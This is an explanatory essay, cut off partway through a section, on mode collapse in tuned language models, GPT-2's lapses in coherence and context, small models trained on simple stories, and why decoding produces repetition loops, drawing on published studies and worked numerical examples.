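The 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by a researcher who writes as janus, described a tuned model that gave nearly the same answer every time. Janus asked two OpenAI models "are bugs real?" One was davinci, a base model, and the other was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Davinci's replies varied, while text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer and that each person must decide. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%, and it used almost the same template when asked whether AIs are real.

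Both models are now obsolete, but the term "mode collapse" from the title is still in use. It means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few similar answers where many were possible. Janus took the name from a common fault of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator.

The stock answer was also hard to change. When Janus changed words early in the reply and let the model continue with greedy decoding, the model usually accommodated the change for a sentence or so and then returned to the same ending, once word for word. Janus found no such "attractors" in the base model. The tuned model also had them in fiction, where OpenAI is unlikely to have trained for them. In story after story about a lawyer hired by an AI, the lawyer walked out almost at once.

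In the original post, Janus blamed mode collapse on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people rate highly. Janus later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had described only a "similar but slightly different" method that used the same human feedback data. RLHF can cause mode collapse, but evidently other kinds of tuning can too.

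### Why rewards concentrate the answers

In the usual form of RLHF, an algorithm looks for the distribution p over whole responses y that maximises the average reward r, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p‖p_base)

The number β sets the price of moving away. With some rearranging, the expression becomes a constant minus β KL(p‖p*), where

p*(y) = p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

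and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best possible p is p* itself. The ideal result of this training is therefore the base model's distribution, with each response multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose someone asks what to give their father for his birthday, and the base model suggests a book 50% of the time, a bottle of whisky 30% and a kite 20%. Raters like all three but mildly prefer the book to the whisky and the whisky to the kite, so the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. With β at 0.2, the factors are about 148, 12 and 1.

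| Suggestion | Base model | Reward | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 50% | 1 | 66% | 95% |
| Whisky | 30% | 0.5 | 24% | 5% |
| Kite | 20% | 0 | 10% | 0.3% |

The kite has almost disappeared, though nobody thought it was a bad idea. If the raters had liked all three equally, the shares would have stayed at 50, 30 and 20. The penalty does little to preserve the kite because it weights each response by how often the new model gives it. The penalty for dropping the kite altogether would be only about 0.04 units of reward, whereas the loss in pretraining would be infinite.

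If raters prefer familiar text, tuning would narrow the answers even among equally good suggestions. Suppose raters give familiar responses a small bonus, equal to α times the logarithm of the response's probability under the base model. The formula then raises each base probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, it squares them, and the shares go from 50, 30 and 20 percent to about 66, 24 and 11 percent. This is the same as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.5.

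Real training only approximates the formula. It usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and it stops before reaching the optimum. A model also can't be rewarded for a response it never produces. DPO has the same optimum in theory, but it learns from a limited set of pairs. The reward model is an imperfect measure of human judgement, and training can exploit its mistakes. *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes a model that OpenAI trained too hard against a reward model for summaries, until it summarised every post using the same template, including the misspelling "postponees". Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus an anecdote about a model rewarded for positive sentiment that steered every text towards a wedding party.

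*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) measured how much variety each training stage removes. Models were given 53 story ideas from a Reddit forum for writers and wrote 50 stories for each. On two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models with public checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning reduced the variety of the stories, DPO reduced it much more, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers made little further difference. This result fits the formula, since preference training is the stage that rewards small differences in taste. However, the evidence comes from only one pipeline, in which DPO always came second.

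The formula also explains why a higher temperature doesn't restore the lost answers. Temperature makes a distribution more even without changing the ranking of the answers, but rewards can change the ranking. If the raters had given the kite 1 and the other two presents 0, the kite would have had a probability of 97%. When Janus asked text-davinci-002 the question about bugs at a temperature of 1.4, it replied much as before. At 1.9 its reply soon became incoherent, but until then it was still heading for the same stock answer.

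### Random numbers, games and poems

Most requests have better and worse answers, so some narrowing could be improvement. A request for a random number is a cleaner test because no answer is better than another. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each. One is Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three come from Tulu, an open tuning recipe, and were trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or the full sequence, which includes reinforcement learning.

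Each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were far from perfectly even, but the tuned models' answers deviated from an even spread roughly ten times as much or more. Llama-Instruct gave 7 most of the time. Among the tuned models, the one with only supervised fine-tuning deviated least. Every 70-billion-parameter model gave less even answers than its smaller counterpart.

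People also favour 7 when they pick a random number, and 7 was already the base models' most frequent answer. The tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a human bias that the base models had picked up in a weak form. But if a model is imitating a person who names a number, nobody knows how evenly its answers should be spread. To avoid this ambiguity, Janus reworded the request in 2022 so that the speaker reported the roll of a fair die. Text-davinci-002 still strongly favoured one result, usually the highest.

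When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, the totals became much more even, and three of the four large tuned models now had more even totals than the base model. This was because the tuned models avoided repeats. Every tuned model's most common result was a sequence with no repeats, which happens only about once in 650 tries when ten numbers are drawn fairly from eleven. The base models most often produced three repeats, which is also the most common number in fair draws.

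The researchers then had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors and a simple hide-and-seek. The opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move, so only a player who chose evenly at random was safe. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
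|---|---|---|
| Ideal random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the base model typically gave its most likely move a probability near 0.5, compared with one third for a random player. Llama-Instruct sometimes gave a single move a probability close to 1. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, another pattern found in people. All the models would have been harder to beat for an opponent who could not see these probabilities than for one who could.

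For the last test, the three most important large models (the base, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu) each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People on the survey site Prolific compared random pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the poem rated most original on every topic, but never the one rated most pleasant. Its best coffee poem mentions adenosine and synapses, while the two winning coffee poems from the tuned models both open with the aroma and mention the day at the end.

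The raters' preferences correlated modestly with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Such preferences would push preference training towards familiar text. The raters weren't unanimous, since the base model's poems had the lowest median rank but one of them was the favourite on its topic. Four contests are also very few. If the three models were equally original, the base model would still come first for originality in all four about once in 81 tries.

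### Whether different models give the same answers

If raters everywhere like similar things, tuned models from different companies could also converge on each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tests this with Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended questions from real users. It compares repeated answers from one model, compares answers from different models, and checks whether rewording the question makes the answers more varied. In its best-known example, it reports that when models were asked to write a metaphor involving time, their responses fell into just two clusters. It concludes that the problem has to be fixed in training.

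In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) disputed three of these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They labelled each metaphor by what it compares time to, and neither these labels nor several kinds of cluster analysis supported the claim that the metaphors form two clusters. They also objected to the baseline, because *Artificial Hivemind* compares the similarity of answers to one question with the similarity of answers to unrelated questions. Two people's answers about time will also be more alike than an answer about time and an answer about tax, so much of the measured similarity comes from sharing a question. Some similarity remained after accounting for this. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, without any new training.

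Whether the hivemind is real remains an open question. The most helpful comparison would be with a group of people answering the same questions. The evidence for narrowing within a single model is much stronger, because the tuned model is compared with its own base version.

### Grammar and pet words

Tuning changes style as well as content. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each of 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, fiction, blogs and film scripts, and asked them to write 500 more in the same style. To compare these continuations with what the human authors had written next, the researchers counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to tell kinds of writing apart.

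GPT-4o, a chat-tuned model from OpenAI, used present participial clauses, as in "she left the room, slamming the door", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nominalisations, which are nouns such as "development" made from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often, and the passive voice without a named agent about half as often. The tuned versions of Llama 3 also used participial clauses and nominalisations more often than people did, even when continuing informal speech. The Llama base models were much closer to the human rates. The larger models were no closer to those rates than the smaller ones.

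The vocabulary shows the same split. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The base models' most overused words mostly came from quirks in single documents. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times.

Reinhart and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate human text from each model's text. A simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature was right about 75% of the time for the Llama base models and usually well over 90% of the time for the other models. A classifier that also considers combinations of features did much better on the base models. So the base models' text is harder to recognise, but it still doesn't combine features quite as human writing does.

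*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* ran a similar test on 16 models, again having them continue human texts. It combined Biber's features into six dimensions, such as how narrative a text is, and measured how far each model's continuations shifted along them. It then compared that shift with the difference between the two halves of the human texts. The best model in English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, shifted about as much as the human texts did between halves.

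The old base model davinci-002 also did very well. It did best on the dimension that contrasts references the reader must work out from the situation, such as "over there", with explicit ones. Most other models were too explicit. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček say this is likely because OpenAI had neither tuned davinci-002 nor trained it on text from earlier language models. Their results fit the part of this conjecture about tuning better than the part about training text, because the Llama base model, which also had no chat tuning but may have learned from machine-written text, beat davinci-002 overall.

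A chat-tuned model's style also depends on the prompt and the sampling temperature. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, did very well when it simply continued a text at a temperature of 1, but came second to last at a temperature of 0. Switching from plain continuation to chat mode changed its style mainly in fiction, and little in news and academic writing. With ChatGPT's long system prompt, its style moved closer to that of newer OpenAI models. Part of what looks like a permanent loss therefore comes from the assistant persona, which a different format can weaken.

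*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs that different generations of models wrote for *New York Times* stories. Tuned models from the later generation, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, used a narrower range of grammatical constructions and word types than base models from 2023, while the newspaper's own writing barely changed. This is consistent with chat tuning narrowing a model's writing, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning because the later models also had different training data and a different prompt. Greater variety also didn't always make the writing more human, since the older models used a wider range of word types than the journalists did.

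### How few tokens have to change

These differences in style can come from changes at a small share of token positions. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin and colleagues took answers from chat-tuned models and checked how the base versions ranked each token. At most positions, both models ranked the same token first. The main exceptions were stylistic, such as connecting words and the phrases that introduce a safety warning. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mostly teaches a model an assistant's style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

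The later results on variety are compatible with this count, but they include changes that it misses. When West and Potts asked base and tuned models for a random number, 7 was the first choice of both. A comparison of first choices would show no change, although the base model gives 7 slightly more often than other numbers and the tuned model gives it most of the time. In the psychology experiments of Binz and colleagues, tuning also changed some of the first choices, in answers where style played no part.

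A single changed token can also redirect everything after it. In janus's plots of the replies about bugs, once text-davinci-002 had started with a line break, it had a more than 50% chance of continuing with "There is no". Much of the remaining reply could then follow from ordinary prediction, since a base model would also be unlikely to reach a firm yes after those words.

### What the narrowing buys

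Variety is only useful if the texts are good. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that base models given a plain text prompt for a story often produced repetitive text or something that wasn't a story. To compare the models fairly, they had to start each one with the first 20 tokens of a human story. Even then, the tuned models' stories fell within the range of the human ones more often than the base models' did, though they covered less of that range. Milička and colleagues couldn't get usable Czech text from davinci-002 or either version of Llama 3.1, so they had no true base model to compare.

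Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, argue that studies of variety overlook text length. They sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts in mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing, from the base and tuned versions of three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Tuning made the models less uncertain per token, as other studies had found. But base models tended to be more predictable in longer responses, and tuning weakened or reversed this tendency in 11 of 12 comparisons.

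Length can make up for some of the lost choice. A story with fewer options at each word can still have more possible versions in total if it is much longer. Measured over whole stories, total uncertainty rose by 29% after tuning for Gemma 3, stayed about the same for Qwen3, and fell by 64% for Llama 3.1.

Cheng and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the next token was almost three times as strongly associated with differences in meaning in tuned models as in base models. They interpret this as a sign that tuned models use their remaining uncertainty better, to vary what they say rather than how they say it. But if differences in meaning depend more on uncertainty in tuned models, each further loss of uncertainty reduces those differences more. At the same length and an average level of uncertainty, the tuned models' responses were also less varied in meaning.

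Tuned models are closer to people than base models are on one measure of conversation, how much a reply reuses the grammar of the previous turn. People do this without noticing. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, used 707 everyday dialogues in which models had replaced one of the speakers. She broke each turn into grammar rules, such as "article plus noun makes a noun phrase", and counted how many rules from the previous turn appeared again in the reply. In all eight pairs of models, the tuned version reused more of the other speaker's rules than its base version did, with odds 1.56 times as high.

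Most of this extra reuse comes from the tuned models' longer or more complex replies, which contain more rules of every kind, rather than from closer attention to the other speaker. Their replies also overlapped more with turns from unrelated conversations. Once Eberstadt held the number of rules in the reply constant, the tuned models' odds of reuse were 0.60 times those of the base models. With the same control, the base models' odds were two to two and a half times those of people, while the tuned models' odds were level with people's or slightly higher. Replies were limited to 40 tokens, so the results might differ in longer exchanges.

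### Getting the variety back

Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. When janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter running a random number function, its numbers became fairly evenly distributed, more so than davinci's. This worked much less well inside a chat. In other tasks, giving the model a few deliberately varied examples helped. These results, like those of Schaeffer and colleagues, suggest that tuning makes many answers improbable in the usual format without removing the model's ability to write them.

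Peeperkorn and colleagues went further and used the base model to help choose each token. Their "conformative decoding" first applies top-p sampling with p = 0.95 to the tuned model's probabilities. It then averages the two models' log probabilities for the remaining tokens and samples a token from the result. Suppose the tuned model gives three words 80%, 16% and 4%, and the base model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Top-p sampling removes the third word and leaves the others at 83% and 17%. Averaging with the base model changes this to 74% and 26%.

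The stories became more varied with no loss of quality on automatic measures. The gains were modest because the base model could only choose among the words that remained after the tuned model's cut. When a tuned model gives one word a 99% probability, as text-davinci-002 often did, no other word remains. Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least variety in tuning, was an exception, and its stories for the same idea did not become more varied. Peeperkorn and colleagues also tried bringing in the base model before the cut, which gave more variety but often produced poor text.

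## GPT-2's stories: small models, short context windows and lost threads

Base models keep much of the variety that chat tuning removes, but their fluent sentences don't always make sense together. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, is the best-known example. It came in four sizes, from 117 million parameters (124 million by later counts) to 1.5 billion, all with a context window of 1,024 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained them on about 8 million web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts, as they describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019).

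OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, lists the model's failures: repetitive text, unnatural changes of topic, and "world modeling failures" such as fires that burn under water. Getting a good sample usually took a few tries. About half of the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects.

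Repetition loops have a separate mechanism. Impossible scenes and lost threads can arise in two ways. The model may fail to use a relevant fact that is in its context window, which happens less often in larger models. Or the fact may have dropped out of the window, in which case a larger model does no better than a small one.

### Contradictions inside the window

GPT-2's most famous sample continues a made-up news item about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The researchers used top-k sampling, drawing each token from the 40 most probable, and picked the best of ten attempts. GPT-2 named the animals after "their distinctive horn" and in the next sentence called them "four-horned". In the story, the unicorns were unknown to science, yet their mystery had lasted almost two centuries. They might descend from a lost race of people who lived there before "the arrival of humans",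 and two paragraphs later GPT-2 called these ancestors "a lost alien race". The whole sample is under 400 words long, so every earlier sentence was still in the context window.

Radford and colleagues also published samples that they did not pick by hand, with the smallest and largest models side by side. Each model received 768 tokens of a real web page and wrote 256 more. Together these exactly fill the 1,024-token context window, so none of the mistakes in these samples can come from text that had dropped out of it.

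One of the pages gives short biographies of American Civil War soldiers. It breaks off partway through the entry on William Collins, who was born in Sacketts Harbor, New York, went "over the hill" in 1861, and faced a trial when he returned three years later. The smallest model wrote that he was tried "on military charges". It mentioned some engineering training from "his native New York", but three sentences later wrote that he "returned home to England". The largest model used more of the page. It made the charge desertion, finished Collins's biography and moved on to another soldier, as the page does. But this soldier, a Captain Dall, was born in 1829 and joined the army in 1836, when he would have been six or seven, and after the war he was promoted to second lieutenant, a lower rank than captain.

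The smallest model then jumped from Collins to a Reuters report from Moscow about the war in Syria. Just before the jump, it had produced the special token that marks the end of a document, so it was starting a new text. The jump is therefore probably not a failure, even though it looks like the worst change of topic in the paper. Some of the topic switches that people noticed in GPT-2's output may have come from software that continued past this token.

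### Why a model leaves a fact unused

Training rewards a small model only slightly for keeping a story's facts consistent. Suppose a story mentions once that Ines, a lighthouse keeper, can't speak. Over the next 1,000 tokens, perhaps two depend on this fact, such as a "nodded" where another character would have "said" something. If tracking the fact raises the probability of those two tokens from 10% to 90%, it reduces the log loss by 2.2 on each, or 0.0044 per token averaged over the passage. A slight improvement in grammar that raises the probability of every token by a twentieth, say from 20% to 21%, reduces the loss by 0.049 per token, about 11 times as much.

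A small model has a limited number of parameters, and training uses them where they lower the loss most. Knowledge of grammar and topic helps the model predict nearly every sentence, but keeping track of who can speak, who has left the room or how many horns an animal has helps only occasionally. A method for tracking one kind of fact may also be useless for another.

Some findings about GPT-2's invented words fit this account. Some of GPT-2's tokens are pieces of words, so it can form words that never appeared in its training text. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, checked these words by hand and found that 94% fitted the grammar of their sentences, compared with 97% of the new words in human text. In one sentence, GPT-2 invented a people called the Huamangas and correctly used the plural verb "have", even though a 19-word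 clause containing three singular nouns separated the name from the verb.

The generated text contradicted itself over much shorter distances. A "4ml tank" held 10.4 ml of liquid, and a device weighed 1,240 pounds or 735 kilograms, though 1,240 pounds is about 562 kilograms. So distance alone doesn't explain the mistakes. English verbs have to agree with their subjects in almost every sentence, so training rewards a model for learning the rule, but few web pages require it to keep track of a tank's capacity.

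GPT-2 was also weak at forming acronyms. McCoy and colleagues found 75 new acronyms that GPT-2 had generated alongside their full names, and only 28% suited the name. For example, it shortened "Extremely Large Interactive Neutrino Experiment" to "ELIGO". In human text, 17 of 21 new acronyms were suitable. The comparison is a little unfair, since GPT-2 processes text as tokens and has no direct access to the letters inside them.

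A test called LAMBADA measures more directly whether a model uses the wider context. The model has to supply the last word of a passage, and a person needs at least 50 tokens of context to guess that word. People get more than 95% right. The four GPT-2 models, from smallest to largest, got 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%. All four had the same context window, so the improvement must come from how the larger models used the text in it.

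Most of the largest model's wrong answers were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it. It scored only 53% until Radford and colleagues barred it from answering with very common words such as "the". The test caused some of these errors, because nothing in the passage shows that the sentence is about to end. Even so, the largest GPT-2 was much worse than people at using text that fit entirely within its context window.

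### Facts that have dropped out of the window

Now suppose the sentence about Ines comes at token 50 of a much longer story. GPT-2 can use only the previous 1,024 tokens to compute each new one, so token 1,074 is the last it can compute using token 50. When it computes token 1,100, the window covers tokens 76 to 1,099 and no longer includes the sentence about Ines.

If somebody knocks at the lighthouse door at this point, the model has to write who opens it. The lighthouse, the storm and the gloomy tone are still in the window, so the model will probably keep all three. It may also infer that a lighthouse has a keeper, and write that an old man called Thomas shouted to the visitor to come in. This is a good prediction given the text in the window. A model with a thousand times as many parameters could do no better, because the same 1,024 tokens could come from a story without Ines.

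GPT-2 can lose part of a character just as easily. If the story mentions Ines again at token 700 but doesn't repeat that she can't speak, her name will stay in the window after that fact has dropped out, and the model may then give her dialogue. Each mention keeps a fact in the window for another 1,024 tokens. Nearly every paragraph renews the setting, the tense and the narrator's voice, so a long story can keep its style even as its characters change because facts stated only once have disappeared.

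GPT-2's window held about 930 words, by McCoy and colleagues' estimate of 1.1 tokens per word, which is short even for amateur fiction. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See et al., 2019) used about 303,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people write from each other's prompts. The researchers cut every story to 1,000 words but still had to drop 29% of them because the prompt and story together did not fit in the window.

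Context windows have since grown about a thousandfold. DeepSeek's V4 models have a window of a million tokens, which could hold around nine novels of 100,000 words each at the same rate, so the facts of an ordinary story no longer fall outside the window. A model can still fail to use them. For example, the larger Olmo 3 base model did worse at finding and counting items in RULER's longer inputs, even though these fitted inside its window.

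Keeping a novel consistent is probably harder than the tasks in RULER. A RULER prompt specifies the item to find, so the model can match that request against the text. When somebody knocks at the lighthouse door, the story contains no question about whether Ines can speak, so the model has to recall this unprompted at the token where it affects the story.

### Recognising a good story and writing one

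See and colleagues tested how much GPT-2 uses its context. They fine-tuned the smallest version on the Reddit stories and compared it with the Fusion Model, a 255-million-parameter story-generation model that other researchers had designed to keep stories relevant to their prompts.

In one test, the models computed the probability of each of 1,000 human stories under its real prompt and under nine prompts from other stories. GPT-2 gave the story its highest probability under the real prompt 80% of the time, compared with 40% for the Fusion Model and 10% for random guessing. GPT-2, a general-purpose model trained on far more varied text, used the prompt much better than the Fusion Model, which was built to write stories from prompts and had twice as many parameters.

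For the other test, the researchers took the first 15 sentences of each story and made 14 altered versions, each with one pair of neighbouring sentences swapped. A model failed if it gave any altered version a higher probability than the original. GPT-2 failed on 2.2% of stories and the Fusion Model on 3.4%, while guessing would fail on 93%. Both models were worse at detecting swaps near the beginning. This suggests that they were using the earlier sentences to predict the later ones, although swaps at the start of a story may be harder to detect.

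These are very good scores for a model whose own stories make so little sense. In one prompt from the forum, the queen of England lives longer every time somebody says "long live the queen". When See and colleagues limited GPT-2 to the 10 most probable tokens at each step, it wrote that "this queen is the queen of England" and then had her explain that this queen was the reason she was not allowed to die. When they let it choose from the 1,000 most probable tokens, it wrote of "an odd occasion for the Queen of England to meet with her" and of a plane that sat idle at "3:26 PM on a Thursday night".

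The way the test combines probabilities helps reconcile the two kinds of result. Suppose that swapping two sentences makes each of 200 tokens only 2% less probable. These differences multiply, so the altered story is about 57 times less probable than the original, and the model passes the test easily. When the model writes, it picks one token at a time, and a 2% difference hardly affects each choice, so a model that is only weakly sensitive to order can pass the test without being able to write a good story.

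This may also explain why a model in the earlier experiment wrote fairly good continuations of shuffled Wikipedia openings. The model may well have assigned the shuffled words a very low probability, but it still had to generate text after them, and the words were enough to establish a topic in any order.

Changing the sampling method did not solve the problem. With few tokens to choose from, GPT-2 repeated itself and copied more words from the prompt than human authors do. As See and colleagues let it choose from more tokens, its stories came to match human ones in sentence length, mix of nouns and verbs, and how often words recurred. But when the researchers read the stories, they found that the text lacked common sense and coherence between sentences. They did not measure this with human judges, and they tested only the smallest GPT-2. The stories were only 150 words long, so the context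 window was not the cause here either.

### How much of the text was new

A language model can produce a coherent page by copying one, so to judge how coherently GPT-2 writes on its own, we need to know how much of its text was copied from its training data. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-2 the openings of 1,000 web pages that it had not trained on and had it write 1,100 tokens after each. They then searched the training text and the preceding context for every sequence of words it produced. For comparison, they did the same with the pages' real continuations.

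GPT-2 was less original than people over short sequences of words, but more original over longer ones. Human text had 1.4 to 3.3 times as many new two-word sequences as the output of the models in the study, but sequences of more than six words were new more often in GPT-2's text. About 64% of GPT-2's sentences had a grammatical structure not found in the training text, compared with 61% of the human ones. Radford and colleagues had found a similar result in their own samples, most of which shared less than 1% of their eight-word sequences with the training text. The median for real web pages was 2.6%, presumably because people quote and reuse standard wording.

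The shortage of new word pairs seems to come largely from sampling. These results are for top-k sampling with k at 40, which discards less likely words at every step. McCoy and colleagues also tried top-p sampling with p at 0.95, and scored each word by the length of the shortest new sequence that ended with it, up to five. The average was 4.41 for GPT-2 and 4.47 for people, so by this measure GPT-2 copied very slightly less than people did. Model size had no clear effect.

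In several exceptional cases, the entire passage that GPT-2 wrote, over 1,000 words long, was in the training text. McCoy and colleagues suspect that this happens with passages that occur there many times, and they found that the long sequences their models copied were much more common in the training text than other sequences of the same length. The Gettysburg Address occurs about 40 times in GPT-2's training text. Given the speech's first sentence and a half, GPT-2 reproduced the rest under greedy decoding, but under pure sampling it typically departed from the text within 100 to 200 tokens.

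GPT-2 generated most of its sensible paragraphs itself rather than copying them from its training data, and the same is true of mistakes like the four-horned unicorns. Long samples with no mistakes are the ones to suspect of being copied.

### Tiny models that keep the thread

Small models may lose the thread of a story because grammar and topic use up their parameters. If so, a much smaller model should be able to keep the thread when it has less to learn. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) tests this with very short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models trained on these stories wrote consistent stories several paragraphs long, with almost perfect grammar, even with fewer than 10 million parameters. Some had only one layer, while the smallest GPT-2 has 12.

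By contrast, according to *TinyStories*, models the size of the smallest GPT-2 can rarely keep English text coherent and consistent "beyond a few words". That is harsh, since the smallest GPT-2 kept to the subject of Collins's career for several sentences, though it had him return home to the wrong country. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of model shows that coherence doesn't simply require many parameters.

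Many people concluded that models, like children, learn best from simple language. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, tested this by separating the effects of simple words and predictable text. They had a chat-tuned Llama model write one set of stories in the style of *TinyStories*, and another from nearly the same template but with the vocabulary of an American graduate admissions test. They then trained models on each set and on ordinary web pages. These models had between 262,000 and 33 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. A larger chat-tuned Llama model rated the coherence of the text they produced.

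The difficult words did not keep the small model from writing coherently. After training on the adult stories, the 33-million-parameter model continued similar stories about as coherently as Llama 3.1 70B, which is about 2,000 times its size. It also learned faster. Its coherence score was above 85 after one pass through the data, while the models trained on children's stories started lower and needed several passes to catch up.

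Small models trained on web pages did much worse, even after accounting for web pages being less coherent to begin with. The web pages were about as hard to read as the adult stories (readability scores of 68 and 65, compared with 93 for the children's stories), but they contained far more distinct word sequences. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick conclude that small models learn well from text that is statistically simple, whatever its vocabulary.

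This fits the calculation about Ines. When a template makes most of the wording predictable, a model needs few parameters for grammar and topic and can use more for the plot. The narrowness of chat-tuned writing is also an advantage here, since a chat-tuned model wrote the training stories and their sameness probably helped make them easy to learn. One weakness in the evidence is that the judge belonged to the same family as the model that wrote the stories, so it may have scored text higher for resembling its own.

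The small models had not just memorised their stories, because many of the three- to five-word sequences they wrote did not appear in the training text. But they were coherent only when given prompts that resembled their training text. When Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick gave the models trained on adult stories the opening of a children's story, the continuations were much less coherent, although the two sets of stories differed little except in vocabulary and intended reader. GPT-2 had to use its parameters to model 8 million web pages on every subject that Reddit users found interesting, but it could at least attempt to write about all of those subjects.

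## Repetition loops: why a model says the same sentence forever

A language model can fall into a repetition loop, writing the same span of text until the software stops it. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Given an opening about the rim of a lunar crater, the model wrote one sentence about the crater's age, then repeated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" again and again.

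### Why the most probable text repeats

The easiest way to get a loop is to search for the most probable text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, generating 5,000 passages with each decoding method. They counted a passage as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. One method, beam search, extends several candidate texts at once and keeps those with the highest total probability.

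| Text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.3 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |

The perplexities show that GPT-2 gives the loops a far higher probability than human writing, so beam search's repetition is not caused by a failure to find more probable text. People regularly choose words to which the model gives a fairly low probability, and they rarely write many highly predictable words in a row.

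This can happen even if a model's probabilities are perfect. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are more than 10^28 such mixed sequences, so anyone tossing the coin will see a mixed sequence. Ordinary text likewise contains some less likely words, and greedy decoding removes all of them.

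Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid predictable text because they try not to state the obvious. They therefore conjecture that larger models trained to predict one word at a time will not solve the problem. Their suggestion explains what goes wrong in greedy decoding better than it explains any fault in the model's probabilities, because pure sampling from the same model looped slightly less often than people did. The sampled text tended to be incoherent instead.

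The coin example explains why greedy text is bland, but not why it repeats whole sentences. Coin tosses are independent, whereas each sentence a model writes changes the probability of everything after it.

### Each copy makes the next more likely

Xu and colleagues measured this change by feeding their Wikipedia model each sentence 100 times in a row and comparing the probability of the same word in each copy. For example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens.

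A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, even in the random sentences. The probabilities then rose with almost every further copy until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with, and greedy decoding produces such sentences. Once the model writes one, its tokens become even more probable, and when they are the most probable tokens at every step, greedy decoding repeats the sentence.

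The model had hardly any loops to imitate. Only 0.02% of the sentences in its Wikipedia training text repeat the sentence before them.

Self-reinforcement also occurs in chat-tuned models. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on sentences repeated up to 200 times. By the end, the odds in favour of a typical token in the next copy ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama 3.2 3B to about 66 million to 1 in Gemma 2 9B.

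### How a model copies

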